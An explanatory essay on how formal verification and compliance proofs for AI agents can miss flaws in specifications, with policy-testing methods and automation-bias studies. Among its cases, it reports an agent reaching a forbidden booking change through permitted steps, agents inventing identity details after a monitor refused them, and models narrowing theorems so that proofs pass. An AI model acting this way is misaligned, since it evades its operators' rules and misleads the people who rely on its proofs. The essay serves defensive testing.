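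The word "verified" may have kept people from noticing the wrong constant. A reader who sees a module listed as proved on a status page has little reason to open the file, and Bhargavan counts it as a strength of verification that reviewers can "focus their efforts on the unverified bits". That is sensible advice for code, but a team that follows it still needs someone to read the specification. However, neither firm's account identifies anyone who would have looked but didn't. The claim of verification also helped bring the mistake to light, since Symbolic Software searched the specification in response to Bhargavan's statement that the verified code had no known bugs.

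### A constraint missing from Zcash's Orchard circuit

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that lets people hide whom they pay and how much. In the part of it called Orchard, each payment carries a zero-knowledge proof that the payer owns the money and has not already spent it. The rules are written as a circuit, a large set of equations, and the payer proves that they know secret values that satisfy every equation. The circuit therefore acts as the specification, and anything that satisfies it counts as a valid payment.

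From Orchard's launch in May 2022 until June 2026, the circuit accepted payments it should have refused. Money in Orchard sits in "notes". Each note has an address that contains two points on an elliptic curve, *g* and *pk*, and the owner has a secret key, *ivk*. The circuit was supposed to enforce

*pk* = [*ivk*] *g*

where [*ivk*] *g* means *g* added to itself *ivk* times. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), the public record of the flaw, the part of the circuit that does this multiplication lacked a copy constraint, an equation forcing the point it multiplied to be the *g* from the note. In slightly simplified form, the circuit enforced only

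*pk* = [*ivk*] *g′*, for some point *g′* of the payer's choosing.

In ordinary numbers, suppose a note has *g* = 3 and *pk* = 12, so the right key is 4. A payer who enters the false key 6 should fail, because 6 × 3 is 18, not 12. But if nothing requires the multiplied number to be the note's *g*, the payer can use 2 instead of 3, and the false key passes because 6 × 2 = 12.

The defeated check also ties the note to its nullifier, a serial number that the payer publishes to prevent anyone from spending the same note twice. A payer who bypassed the check could presumably spend one note repeatedly under new serial numbers. In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) confirm that the result was unlimited counterfeit money.

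Ordinary testing doesn't find a gap like this. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026), a review of the repaired circuit, explains that an honest payer's software always supplies matching values, so every normal payment passes with or without the constraint. The auditors found a related weakness in the library that Orchard uses. A programmer can pass what looks like one secret number to two multiplications, and the circuit will accept 5 in one and 11 in the other. Orchard never relies on the two being equal, so the weakness did no harm there.

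Shielded Labs, one of the groups that develop Zcash, hired security engineer Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws before attackers did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and Hornby found the missing constraint the next day while using the model for a targeted review of the Orchard circuit. With the model's help, Hornby then wrote a complete exploit that produced counterfeit coins on a private test network. Developers rushed out a repair, which Wilcox and colleagues date to 1 June in one place and 2 June in another.

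The cryptography cannot show whether anyone exploited the flaw before Hornby found it. A zero-knowledge proof shows only that the equations hold, and they also held for forged payments. Wilcox and colleagues think earlier exploitation unlikely, because the flaw had escaped years of scrutiny by leading cryptographers and few people had the skill and opportunity to find it. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the speed of Hornby's discovery could count for or against it, since it shows how little time a skilled person with a new tool needed. They tell users not to rely on their assessment, and propose a new pool and a count of every coin that moves into it from Orchard. The count could show whether people try to withdraw more from Orchard than was ever deposited. One reader replied under the post that a thief might move the counterfeit coins out before honest holders moved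 theirs.

The word "verified" is unlikely to explain the delay in this case. Computers on the network verified each payment's proof, but Shielded Labs announced a project to formally verify the circuit only after the discovery. Many experts had examined the circuit and missed the gap. Perhaps their reputation discouraged others from looking, but the published accounts contain no evidence of that. A similar gap could affect the zero-knowledge receipts that o1Labs recommends for agents. If the circuit behind a receipt lacks a constraint, a trading agent could exceed its limits and still have a valid receipt, and the privacy that makes the receipt attractive would hide the breach.

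### An assumption that made a proof go through

zkSecurity's audit, which began on 8 June 2026 and lasted a week, also produced a Lean proof about the repaired circuit. The proof covers soundness, meaning that the circuit accepts only true statements, and completeness, meaning that it accepts every true one. It contains no unproved steps except one axiom about the size of a mathematical group, which the auditors consider harmless. They report high confidence in the circuit as a result.

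They also acknowledge that the theorem describes a version of the circuit they translated into Lean by hand with AI assistance. No automated process links that version to the code Zcash runs, so they could have accidentally proved a different circuit correct. They add that people reviewed the specification for the whole circuit but not every specification for its parts.

One of those parts computes a hash, or fingerprint, of a message. For an empty message it should return a fixed point *Q*, but a dishonest prover could make it return −*Q*. This flaw prevented the soundness proof, so the language models that did the translation added the assumption that the message contains at least one piece. That made the theorem true, but it no longer covered the case where the flaw occurs. The assumption holds for Orchard, which never hashes an empty message. The theorem wouldn't apply to another project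 that reused the component and allowed empty messages.

zkSecurity's own AI scanner flagged the empty-message flaw, and the auditors disclosed the workaround in the report that announced the proof, so the label delayed nothing here. But the episode matters for systems such as interwhen, in which a language model writes the specification and the proof together. When a proof won't go through, a model can fix the program or narrow the theorem, and Lean will accept either. Anyone comparing such a specification with the policy should therefore read its preconditions as closely as its conclusions, and ask whether the real system ever receives the inputs they exclude.

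### Two bugs outside what lean-zip proved

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing and unpacking files, and proved much of it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*

The theorem is a strong guarantee against losing data, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Other proofs cover the compression format and the checksums. The theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker would send a file made some other way.

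*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the verified program using a Claude agent equipped with fuzzers, tools that run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs in search of crashes. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs over about 19 hours, and the agent added 48 malicious files modelled on known attacks. The search found two bugs.

One bug came from a missing property in the specification. A ZIP archive lists the size of each file inside it, and lean-zip's archive reader requested that much memory without checking it against the archive's size. A 156-byte archive with a listed file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The standard unzip tool handles such a file without trouble. No proof was wrong, because the archive reader had no theorems.

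The other bug was in the trusted base. When a Lean program requests *n* bytes of memory, the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program needs, adds 24 bytes for its own records. Sizes on a 64-bit machine wrap round to zero at 2^64, so if *n* is 2^64 − 1, the sum is 2^64 + 23, which the machine stores as 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read in far more data, overwriting the memory beyond them. The theorems about lean-zip remain true of the program as Lean defines it, but the compiled program can behave differently. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and the author reported it with a proposed fix. Tether's monitor, also a Lean program, uses the same runtime, but an agent may not have been able to trigger the fault there.

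The author concludes that the verified code held up, and the results support this. None of the runs produced a memory error in the application code, and both bugs lay outside what the proofs covered. However, the tests checked for crashes and memory errors, which Lean's type system largely prevents even in a program with no theorems. The proofs are therefore better evidence than the test results that lean-zip computes the right answers.

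The author worried that an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early, and so deleted the theorems and documentation before the test. This was sensible, but there was no comparison run in which the agent did know, so the experiment can't show whether knowing would have made a difference. The post also doesn't show that faith in Lean had kept people from examining the runtime. Once someone ran a fuzzer on it, the fault took less than a weekend to find.

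### Earlier cases from distributed systems

Researchers had found the same pattern years earlier in distributed systems, where several computers must agree on shared data even when some of them fail. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of bugs in distributed systems that had machine-checked proofs. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) describes these as bugs in the formal specifications and proofs, not in the protocols the computers use to reach agreement. That description is probably too narrow, because the study is better known for faults that arise where verified code depends on unverified code to handle things like the network and the disk. Lean-zip's overflow was a fault of that kind.

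EPaxos, one of these agreement protocols, had a flaw in the design itself, even though its designers published it with a formal specification and a safety proof written by hand. According to *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021), a safety bug was found several years later. A proof that only people have checked is much easier to get wrong than one that a machine has checked, so the case is a reason to distrust the phrase "proved correct" more than formal verification. The 2021 paper does not suggest that the proof discouraged people from looking for bugs, and bugs can also go unnoticed for years in complicated protocols that have no proof.

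Machine checking has since become much easier, so more of the risk now lies in the part that people must read. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind Signal. They worked directly on the instructions that the processor executes, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, and Lean can't check whether those lines are right. They are only 0.4% as long as the proofs, but a mistake like the one in libcrux takes up less than one line.

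## Testing the policy itself

A specification is much shorter than the proofs that depend on it, but people can read one many times without seeing what is wrong. Experts examined Zcash's Orchard circuit for years without noticing the missing equation. A team deciding whether an agent's policy is right can test it as well as read it, much as programmers test code. The steps below are in this order because the later ones reuse outcomes and examples from the earlier ones.

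| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the forbidden outcomes, separately from the permitted actions | Rules that regulate each action and ignore the result | Harms that nobody thought of |
| 2. Check that the rules leave useful work possible and that each can block something | Contradictory rules, and rules that never apply | Rules that apply but are too weak |
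| 3. Run concrete examples with known right answers | Wrong amounts, swapped conditions, values left open | Cases that no example covers |
| 4. Weaken or delete each rule and rerun the examples (mutation testing) | Missing examples, and wording that the examples don't pin down | Faults outside the variants tried |
| 5. Search for sequences that obey every rule and reach a forbidden outcome | Loopholes made of several permitted actions | Actions and outcomes left out of the model |
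| 6. Have someone independent write scenarios, then repeat steps 3 to 5 | Blind spots shared by the author's rules and examples | Blind spots shared by both people |

### Forbidden outcomes

Most policies list what an agent may do, while the organisation usually cares about where things end up. For the basic economy rule, the outcome to forbid might be "a booking sold as basic economy ends with changed flights":

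cabin_sold = basic economy ∧ flights_end ≠ flights_sold

The formula doesn't mention any action, so it applies whatever actions the agent took. Someone who knows the business should write it without looking at the rules, since someone who starts from the rules will probably just restate them. In Tether, by Sistla and colleagues, engineers likewise state invariants separately from the rules and then prove that the rules satisfy them.

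Writing down even one outcome requires some decisions. Airlines sometimes move passengers to other flights themselves, which the formula above would count as a failure. The airline has to decide whether to add "at the customer's request" and, if so, whether a request made after a long delay counts.

The list also needs outcomes the agent must achieve, such as refunding a customer who is entitled to a refund, because an agent that refuses every request never reaches a forbidden outcome.

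### Rules that nothing can satisfy or nothing can break

If one rule lets refunds go only to the original payment card and another lets them go only to travel credit, no refund can satisfy both. But a formula that begins "for every refund call" is true of any run without refund calls, so an agent that never makes a refund call complies with both rules, and its log would show no violations. A tester can expose the conflict by asking a solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas) for a run that obeys all the rules and completes a refund. If there is no such run, the rules conflict.

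A rule can also be vacuous, meaning that nothing could ever break it. Tether's rule against sending data to blocklisted hosts is vacuous until someone puts a host on the list. For each rule, the tester should ask for a run that violates it. For a rule of the form "if A, then B", the tester should also ask for a permitted run in which A happens.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found that programs written by language models can score highly on verification even when much of that verification is vacuous. They measured acceptance, binding and fidelity separately. Acceptance means that the verifier accepts the program, binding means that the program's proof obligation refers to something defined in the specification, and fidelity means that the specification expresses what the user required.

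Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another team's system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. The verifier, Dafny, accepted 99.1% of the samples, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones passed the binding check. Another 94.7% had no postcondition (a statement of what must be true when the program finishes). For those programs, Dafny had checked such things as whether they terminate, but not whether they give the right answer.

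These figures probably reflect the prompt more than the model, because the example in the prompt had no postcondition either. The binding check is also crude. It rejects a meaningful condition if the programmer wrote it directly into the program, and it accepts a named condition that is far too weak. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification, named "MaxCorrect", accepts any number that isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes.

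The researchers measured fidelity with their own system, which rejects any program that fails the binding check. Hidden tests still found failures in 11.48% of 1,080 fully verified samples on one set of problems and 14.82% of 1,545 on another. Some of those failures may come from the translation into another programming language or from faulty tests.

A more direct check turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. Of 1,316 samples that Dafny had accepted and that passed the hidden tests, only 535 passed a set of checks that included this one. Correct code can therefore have a specification that would not have caught incorrect code. Similarly, an agent's good record in trials is weak evidence that its policy's rules are sound, because the agent may have behaved well for unrelated reasons.

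### Concrete examples

An example consists of a situation and the right answer. Its advantage is that people who can't read logic can still check it.

Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, built this step into a system called LeetProof. A language model reads a programming puzzle and writes a formal specification in Lean, along with about ten examples. Before anyone writes the program itself, software runs three checks on each example:

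1. The specification allows the input.
2. The specification accepts the expected output.
3. The specification rejects every other output.

For the last check, the software tries random outputs and small changes to the expected one. In one puzzle, a program must decide whether a list is sorted apart from a rotation. A draft specification required only that the list have this property if the answer is "true". The software found that "false" satisfied the draft even for a list with the property, so a program that always answered "false" would have passed. The draft should have required the answer to be "true" if and only if the list has the property.

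The same check would expose the flaw in the airline's compensation formula, which accepts $100 as well as the correct $50 for one passenger on a delayed flight. The check is easy for puzzles with one right answer, because every other answer is wrong. If an agent's task has several acceptable results, the tester has to list wrong results to try.

Feng and colleagues compared LeetProof's specifications with human-written references for 188 puzzles and report that 97.4% matched the intent. An automated prover showed that 150 of the specifications were equivalent to their references, and people judged the rest. In 16 cases they judged the reference to be at fault, and the benchmark's maintainers have so far acknowledged 15 of those. They counted five specifications as deviating from the intent, three because they were wrong and two because they added a requirement that the puzzle didn't contain.

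A second language model had already reviewed the specifications as a judge but missed seven errors, and random testing caught two. The three specifications that remained wrong were too strict in unusual cases. One applied an input limit to the output as well. All the generated examples happened to stay within the false limits, so no check failed.

Testing also found faults in published, human-written specifications. Feng and colleagues identified 16 defective specifications out of 189 in one benchmark and 18 out of 161 in another. For the first benchmark, nine minutes of random testing exposed 13 of the 16, while the automated prover took about eight hours to check equivalence. Testing this quick is worth running on any policy, including one that experts wrote.

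The 97.4% probably overstates how well a model would formalise a company's policy, because a puzzle, unlike a policy, states nearly everything that matters. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a test with much worse results, in which GPT-4o translated planning problems from ordinary language into a formal one. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model with extra training got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, so these numbers are a poor guide to current ones, and the review rates the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low. But no proof checker can detect when a valid translation has the wrong meaning.

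### Weakened and deleted rules

Mutation testing checks how well a set of tests catches errors. The tester makes a small deliberate change, called a mutation, and sees whether any test fails. For verified software, the tester usually changes the program and checks whether it still meets the specification. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) built a tool that makes 40 kinds of change and ran it on 794 real programs. They examined some of the undetected changes and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

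An undetected change doesn't always mean a weak specification, since the changed program may behave exactly as before. *DafnyCert* (2026) checks for this by also looking for an input on which the two programs give different outputs. If it finds one, the specification accepts two different behaviours, and somebody can ask whether both are acceptable.

A more useful test of an agent's policy is to change the rules and rerun the examples. For instance, one could run three reasonable examples for the basic economy rule against four versions of it. The original checks the cabin just before each call. One variant deletes the rule. Another uses the published formula from He and colleagues, which allows any call that changes the cabin. The last checks the cabin the customer originally bought.

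| Version of the rule | Change flights while in basic economy | Upgrade the cabin only | Change flights on a booking bought in economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Rule deleted | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Any cabin change allowed | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Cabin at purchase | blocked | allowed | allowed |

The examples detect only the deletion. The other three versions give the same results on every example, although they behave very differently in other cases. The tester needs two more examples to distinguish them. One is a single call that upgrades the cabin and changes the flights, which only the published formula allows. The other is a flight change on a booking that the customer bought in basic economy and later upgraded, which the original rule allows and the purchase-cabin version blocks.

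Someone has to decide the right answer for the upgraded booking before adding it to the tests, because the airline's policy doesn't give one. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) sorts undetected changes by whether the specification gives a clear answer. The tests were weak if it does, but if the specification is ambiguous or doesn't cover the case, someone should clarify it. Mutation testing can therefore reveal unasked questions about intent, which may be more valuable than the extra tests.

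Testing a policy can also reveal careless mistakes. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a parser, a program that reads formulas into a checker, written by AI agents. Reviewers made 18 targeted changes to the parser, and the agents' own tests missed 15 of them. Three of those 15 would have let the checker accept false claims, including one that read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to". The project then added 101 tests, which together catch all 18 changes. An agent's policy has many thresholds where the same kind of mistake could occur, such as "within 24 hours" or "at most 2 GB".

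The practice is not yet routine. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites an interview study in which 7 of 30 practitioners said they use mutation testing to check that a property is real, and 8 said they inspect examples.

### Permitted routes to forbidden outcomes

The steps so far mostly examine one action at a time. The next step starts from a fresh booking, applies every action the rules permit, records each new state, and repeats the process from those states until it reaches a forbidden outcome or finds no new states. Engineers call the exhaustive version model checking.

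A small model is enough for the basic economy rule. In this model, a booking has two features, its cabin (basic or economy) and its flights (original or changed), and the agent can change the cabin, the flights or both in one call. The customer bought basic economy, so the search starts at (basic, original), and any state with changed flights is forbidden.

- First call: the rule blocks the flight change and the combined change. It allows the upgrade, which leads to (economy, original).
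- Second call: the cabin is no longer basic economy, so the rule allows the flight change. The booking reaches (economy, changed), which is forbidden.

Claude Opus 4.5 took this route, and a check on single actions passes both calls. The search also finds a route in which, after the upgrade, one combined call can change the flights and return the booking to basic economy. This route takes two calls, whereas Anthropic's system card describes three for the same result. With the formula from He and colleagues, the search succeeds on the first call.

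If the rule instead depends on the cabin at purchase, the upgrade still leads to (economy, original), but the rule blocks every flight change from there and no new states appear. The search has then covered every reachable state, so no sequence of these actions, of any length, ends in changed flights.

That guarantee holds only for the model. Suppose someone adds to the model the other manoeuvre in the system card, cancelling the booking and making a new one. The search still finds nothing, even though the customer ends up on different flights, because the old booking is cancelled rather than changed and the new one keeps its original flights. The fault is now in the forbidden outcome, which is defined by changes to a booking when the airline may care about the customer's trip. When a search finds nothing, the team should recheck its list of outcomes and actions before anyone relies on the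 result.

Security researchers face the same problem when agents combine tools. Reading a confidential file may be fine, and so may contacting a website, but an agent that reads the file and then contacts the website may be leaking it. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tests rules for such cases on 20 scenarios. The full set classified all 20 correctly, and results were substantially worse when the researchers removed the rules about combinations and about whether tools behave as declared.

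An agent can find these routes without anyone asking it to. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they tried other unsafe routes after a refusal, such as inventing a user's identity details. Nobody has replicated the study, and Soteria and Reddy's gates did much better on similar tasks, so the 5% figure is unlikely to be typical. The study does suggest that a persistent agent may also find a loophole that a tester could find in a small model.

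Exhaustive search becomes impractical as the number of features and actions grows. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions. A team can keep the model small by including only the features that appear in a rule or its forbidden outcome. Otherwise, it can limit the length of the action sequences it tests or test sequences at random. These last two methods can find loopholes but can't prove that none exist.

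### Scenarios from someone independent

The errors that survived in LeetProof show why the author of the rules shouldn't write all the tests. The same model wrote the specification and the examples, and when it wrote a nonexistent limit into the specification, its examples stayed within that limit too.

An existing program can also mislead whoever writes its specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a written requirement and a C program meant to meet it, and asked for a formal specification. Of the 1,403 programs in their benchmark, 903 are wrong, and the models weren't told which. Verification against a faithful specification should fail when the program is wrong.

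For each model, only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that was well formed and classified as faithful. That figure may be too low, because the researchers couldn't classify many of the more complex specifications from GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three, with their method, and ran all the models without extended reasoning.

The worst result for a user is a wrong program that passes. This happened 185 times across the three models. In 74 cases the specification was too weak to expose the error, and in the other 111 the specification described the program's faulty behaviour as if it were required. For GPT-5.5, 6 specifications were too weak and 27 described the faulty behaviour as required. Repeated repair helped overall, but GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications peaked after the first round and then declined. Wang and colleagues think further repair may have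 pushed the specifications towards the faulty code.

A company could have a similar problem if it asks a model to write its agent's specification from logs of the agent's past behavior, or if it adjusts the rules until every recorded run passes. If the agent has been paying the wrong compensation for months, the new rules may require the wrong amount. Whoever writes the specification should start from the purpose and the forbidden outcomes, and only then check the logs for conflicts.

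Philipp's project gives the most detailed account of what independent reviewers can find. AI agents wrote all the specifications, code and proofs for a set of programs that check other programs' proofs. A person reviewed whether the specifications matched what was intended but read none of the code or proofs. Other agents, without access to the first agents' sessions, looked for counterexamples, and each one they found became a permanent test.

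One specification, which defines the meaning of a language used inside a program verifier, failed four of its six reviews, although the project's validation tool had reported full success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer constructed a file that two parts of the system read differently, and got the system to certify a false claim. The project's tests had all passed because nobody had thought to compare the two readings.

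The reviews also found defects in SMT-LIB, the published standard that many automated solvers use as a common language. Its definition of one remainder operation has a misplaced parenthesis and can't be parsed. Its rule for converting a string of bits into a floating-point number (the usual computer format for fractions), if taken literally, gives different results from a leading solver on 12,867 inputs. Philipp's specifications follow the standard's evident meaning, and the reviews recorded the differences. Since a standard that experts have used for years contains such errors, a policy recently written by one department probably does too.

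Philipp qualifies the word "independent" because nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so an author and a reviewer might share a misconception. He suggests using a different family of models for one of them. The account describes a single project, so it can't show how often such reviews succeed. An airline may do better with someone who has different experience, such as an employee who handles complaints. That person should receive the purpose of the rules and the list of forbidden outcomes, but not the formulas or the existing examples.

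### Revising the policy

Changing a policy to fix a gap exposed by a test can introduce a new fault. Choi and colleagues studied this with PolicyBank, a system that revises an agent's understanding of its policy during trials before deployment. A developer watches a test run, reports whether the result was right, and can add what should have happened. A language model then decides whether the agent broke the written rule or followed a bad one. If the rule was bad, the model adds or revises an entry for the action involved. The entry records when the action applies, what to check first, who is eligible, and how the new reading differs from the written policy.

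The tests covered three kinds of policy gap. Some rules give a list of examples that the agent treats as complete. Some state a ban but omit a valid exception. Others tie together two things that should be separate, as the clause on compensation for delays does. Follow-up tasks for each gap tested whether a correction would carry over to a different customer or a more complicated request.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded much more often on the airline follow-up tasks when it was given more explanation. Its success rate was 1% with the written policy alone, 31% when the developer reported only pass or fail, 74% with a sentence about what should have happened, and 90% with a clarification of the rule written by a person. When the agent had to succeed four times out of four, the figures were 0%, 0%, 48% and 87%, so reporting only pass or fail did not help by this measure. A reviewer who marks a case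 as wrong should therefore also write down the right result and, if possible, the general rule.

One revision shows why every change needs a full retest. The airline's policy lets insured customers cancel for health or weather reasons. After a test whose expected answer allowed more reasons, PolicyBank widened the rule, and the agent solved the follow-up tasks. The change looked successful until a later test, when the agent approved a voluntary cancellation it should have refused. A further correction separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones.

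PolicyBank stores its revisions as notes for the agent, not as formulas, so an organisation that relies on compliance proofs also has to make each change in the formal specification and repeat the steps above. Until it does, the proofs will keep certifying compliance with the old rule.

### Disagreement over the intent

Choi and colleagues could measure progress because they had an answer key, which they treated as the airline's true requirement. A real organisation may not have one. In one of their follow-up tasks, a customer wants to cancel an insured booking because of a "change of plans". One manager might call that unforeseen and another voluntary, and the distinction PolicyBank arrived at doesn't establish which manager is right. Even among LeetProof's puzzles, Feng and colleagues found three descriptions vague enough to support more than one reasonable specification.

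Testing can make such a disagreement precise. The airline's managers can consider a specific booking instead of arguing about what "cannot be modified" means. For example, a customer bought a ticket in basic economy, upgraded it to economy yesterday and now wants to move to another flight. The fares department may want to refuse, because basic economy is restricted so that passengers who want flexibility pay more. Customer service may want to agree, because the passenger has now paid for economy. Both versions of the rule are consistent, and an agent can provably follow either, so the policy owner has to choose.

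## Estimating how far a proof lowers scrutiny

Somebody has to notice that the policy lets upgraded passengers change flights before the policy owner can decide whether it should. When staff check bookings by hand, one of them may come across a case like Ivan Rossi's and ask about it. If every booking arrives with a valid compliance proof, staff may see no reason to open the file, and passengers could keep using upgrades to change flights for years.

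Most of the relevant experiments concern other automated aids, such as cockpit alarms and robot inspectors, so their implications for compliance proofs depend on how similar the situations are.

### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the effect directly by giving reviewers the airline's policy and a batch of bookings that includes Rossi's, and asking them to report anything that should worry the airline. Half of the reviewers would also see a valid compliance proof for each booking. The researchers would then compare how many people in each group reported that a basic economy passenger had ended up on different flights. Suppose 50% of reviewers would report this without the proofs and 35% would with them. With about 170 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

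A search of computer science preprints turned up no experiment like this, though one could exist in the psychology or medical literature. In *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification*, Carreira, Mendes and colleagues (2021) wrote that nobody had yet studied how formal verification affects people's use and adoption of software. They also warned developers not to overstate the guarantees to users. The same team later ran such a study. It is the closest to a direct test, but it measured people's willingness to use a product, not how closely they examined it.

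### People shown a "verified" label

In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025) asked 200 people what would make them more willing to use a password manager. Of these, 86.5% agreed that they would be more willing if the program were "mathematically correct", with features "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof". The survey did not use the term "formal verification".

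Other options also scored highly. Ease of use for beginners scored 87%, and 76.5% of people said they would be more willing to use a program certified by the "Password Manager Security Group", which the researchers had invented. Most differences between the options were not statistically significant, so people may like a mathematical guarantee about as much as any other reassuring statement.

Their reasons are more informative. Sixty-seven people mentioned mathematics, including one who answered "because mathematics doesn't lie", and more than half mentioned security. The survey's wording encouraged these answers, since "mathematically correct" suggests that the program is right, whereas a proof shows only that it meets a specification.

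Before the survey, the team ran a pilot with 15 people, ten of whom used a password manager with a green icon beside certain features. When the researchers asked which parts were formally verified, six of the ten named the password generator and the storage, three said the whole program, and one couldn't say. Ten acquaintances of the researchers are far too few to establish a rate, and the researchers thought their own explanation might have led people to confuse verification with security. But three people took a guarantee about some parts as a guarantee about everything, which is the kind of mistake that matters most for compliance proofs.

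### People given an automated aid

Many more experiments compare people who have an automated aid with people who don't. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same experiment.

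In a simple flight simulator, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Over eight trials, 100 events required a response. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the other instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

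Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the instruments contradicted them. When asked afterwards, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Knowing that an aid is fallible evidently wasn't enough to make people check it.

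Even so, the students did better with the aid, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the other 12. An organisation that looked only at the total would see an improvement, even though its staff had become much worse at noticing what the aid missed.

Reviewing an agent's work after a proof checker has passed it resembles inspecting goods that someone else has already inspected. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The researchers had actually prepared the marks themselves. The marks were perfect for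 the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 were unmarked.

The students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average (85%), and those who worked with the robot found 3.3 (66%). The evidence is a little weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests, because that value seems to come from a one-sided test. The test statistic in the paper would give about 0.07 in a two-sided test.

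Over the first 240 images, the groups did not differ significantly in how long they searched or how much of each board they uncovered. Both groups said afterwards that they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect the people working with the robot were looking at the boards without taking in what they saw. If so, an airline couldn't detect the problem by measuring how long its reviewers spend on each file.

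The reliability of the earlier check also seems to matter. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a study of document checking in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors only if the first reader was highly reliable. This is worrying for compliance proofs, because a sound proof is never wrong within its scope. The effect was milder in Cymek's own experiments, which simulated the reading of mammograms. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching but found about as many targets, with fewer false alarms. When they couldn't see the marks, they showed no sign of reduced effort.

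Experiments with circuit boards and gauges mainly test whether people notice something visible. To spot a flaw in a policy, a reviewer has to think about what a rule means, which seems to be harder for people. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counted, although every screen displayed those rules.

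Everyone in this experiment saw AI suggestions, so it can't show that the suggestions caused the low figure. People working alone might have struggled just as much with the rules. But once a proof covers the mechanical comparisons, a reviewer still has to judge what the rules mean and whether they are right, and the experiment suggests that people may be poor at this even before they start to rely on the proof.

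Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and these participants rejected fewer. The effect was small, and overall accuracy barely changed because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Still, a company that makes reviewers write a report each time they object to a policy should expect fewer objections. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Among participants who had completed an earlier survey about AI, those with a more favourable view of it let more errors through.

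A reviewer who does investigate may still become more convinced that nothing is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, showed people long answers from a version of GPT-4 and told them that the model was usually but not always right. The participants then researched the questions online, some with guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. A reviewer who starts from a valid proof might likewise look for reasons why the agent's behaviour was acceptable. However, every participant saw the model's answer before researching the question, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their misplaced confidence came from seeing it first.

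### Experts and easy checks

Students and paid online volunteers may not care much whether a circuit board works or an emissions figure is right. People reviewing a policy that affects their own customers may try harder. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments on AI systems that help people analyse data. Nine experiments reported automation bias and four did not. All four had recruited experts for tasks that matched their real work. Three of the nine had also done this, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Most of the other six had used online workers with no stake in the task.

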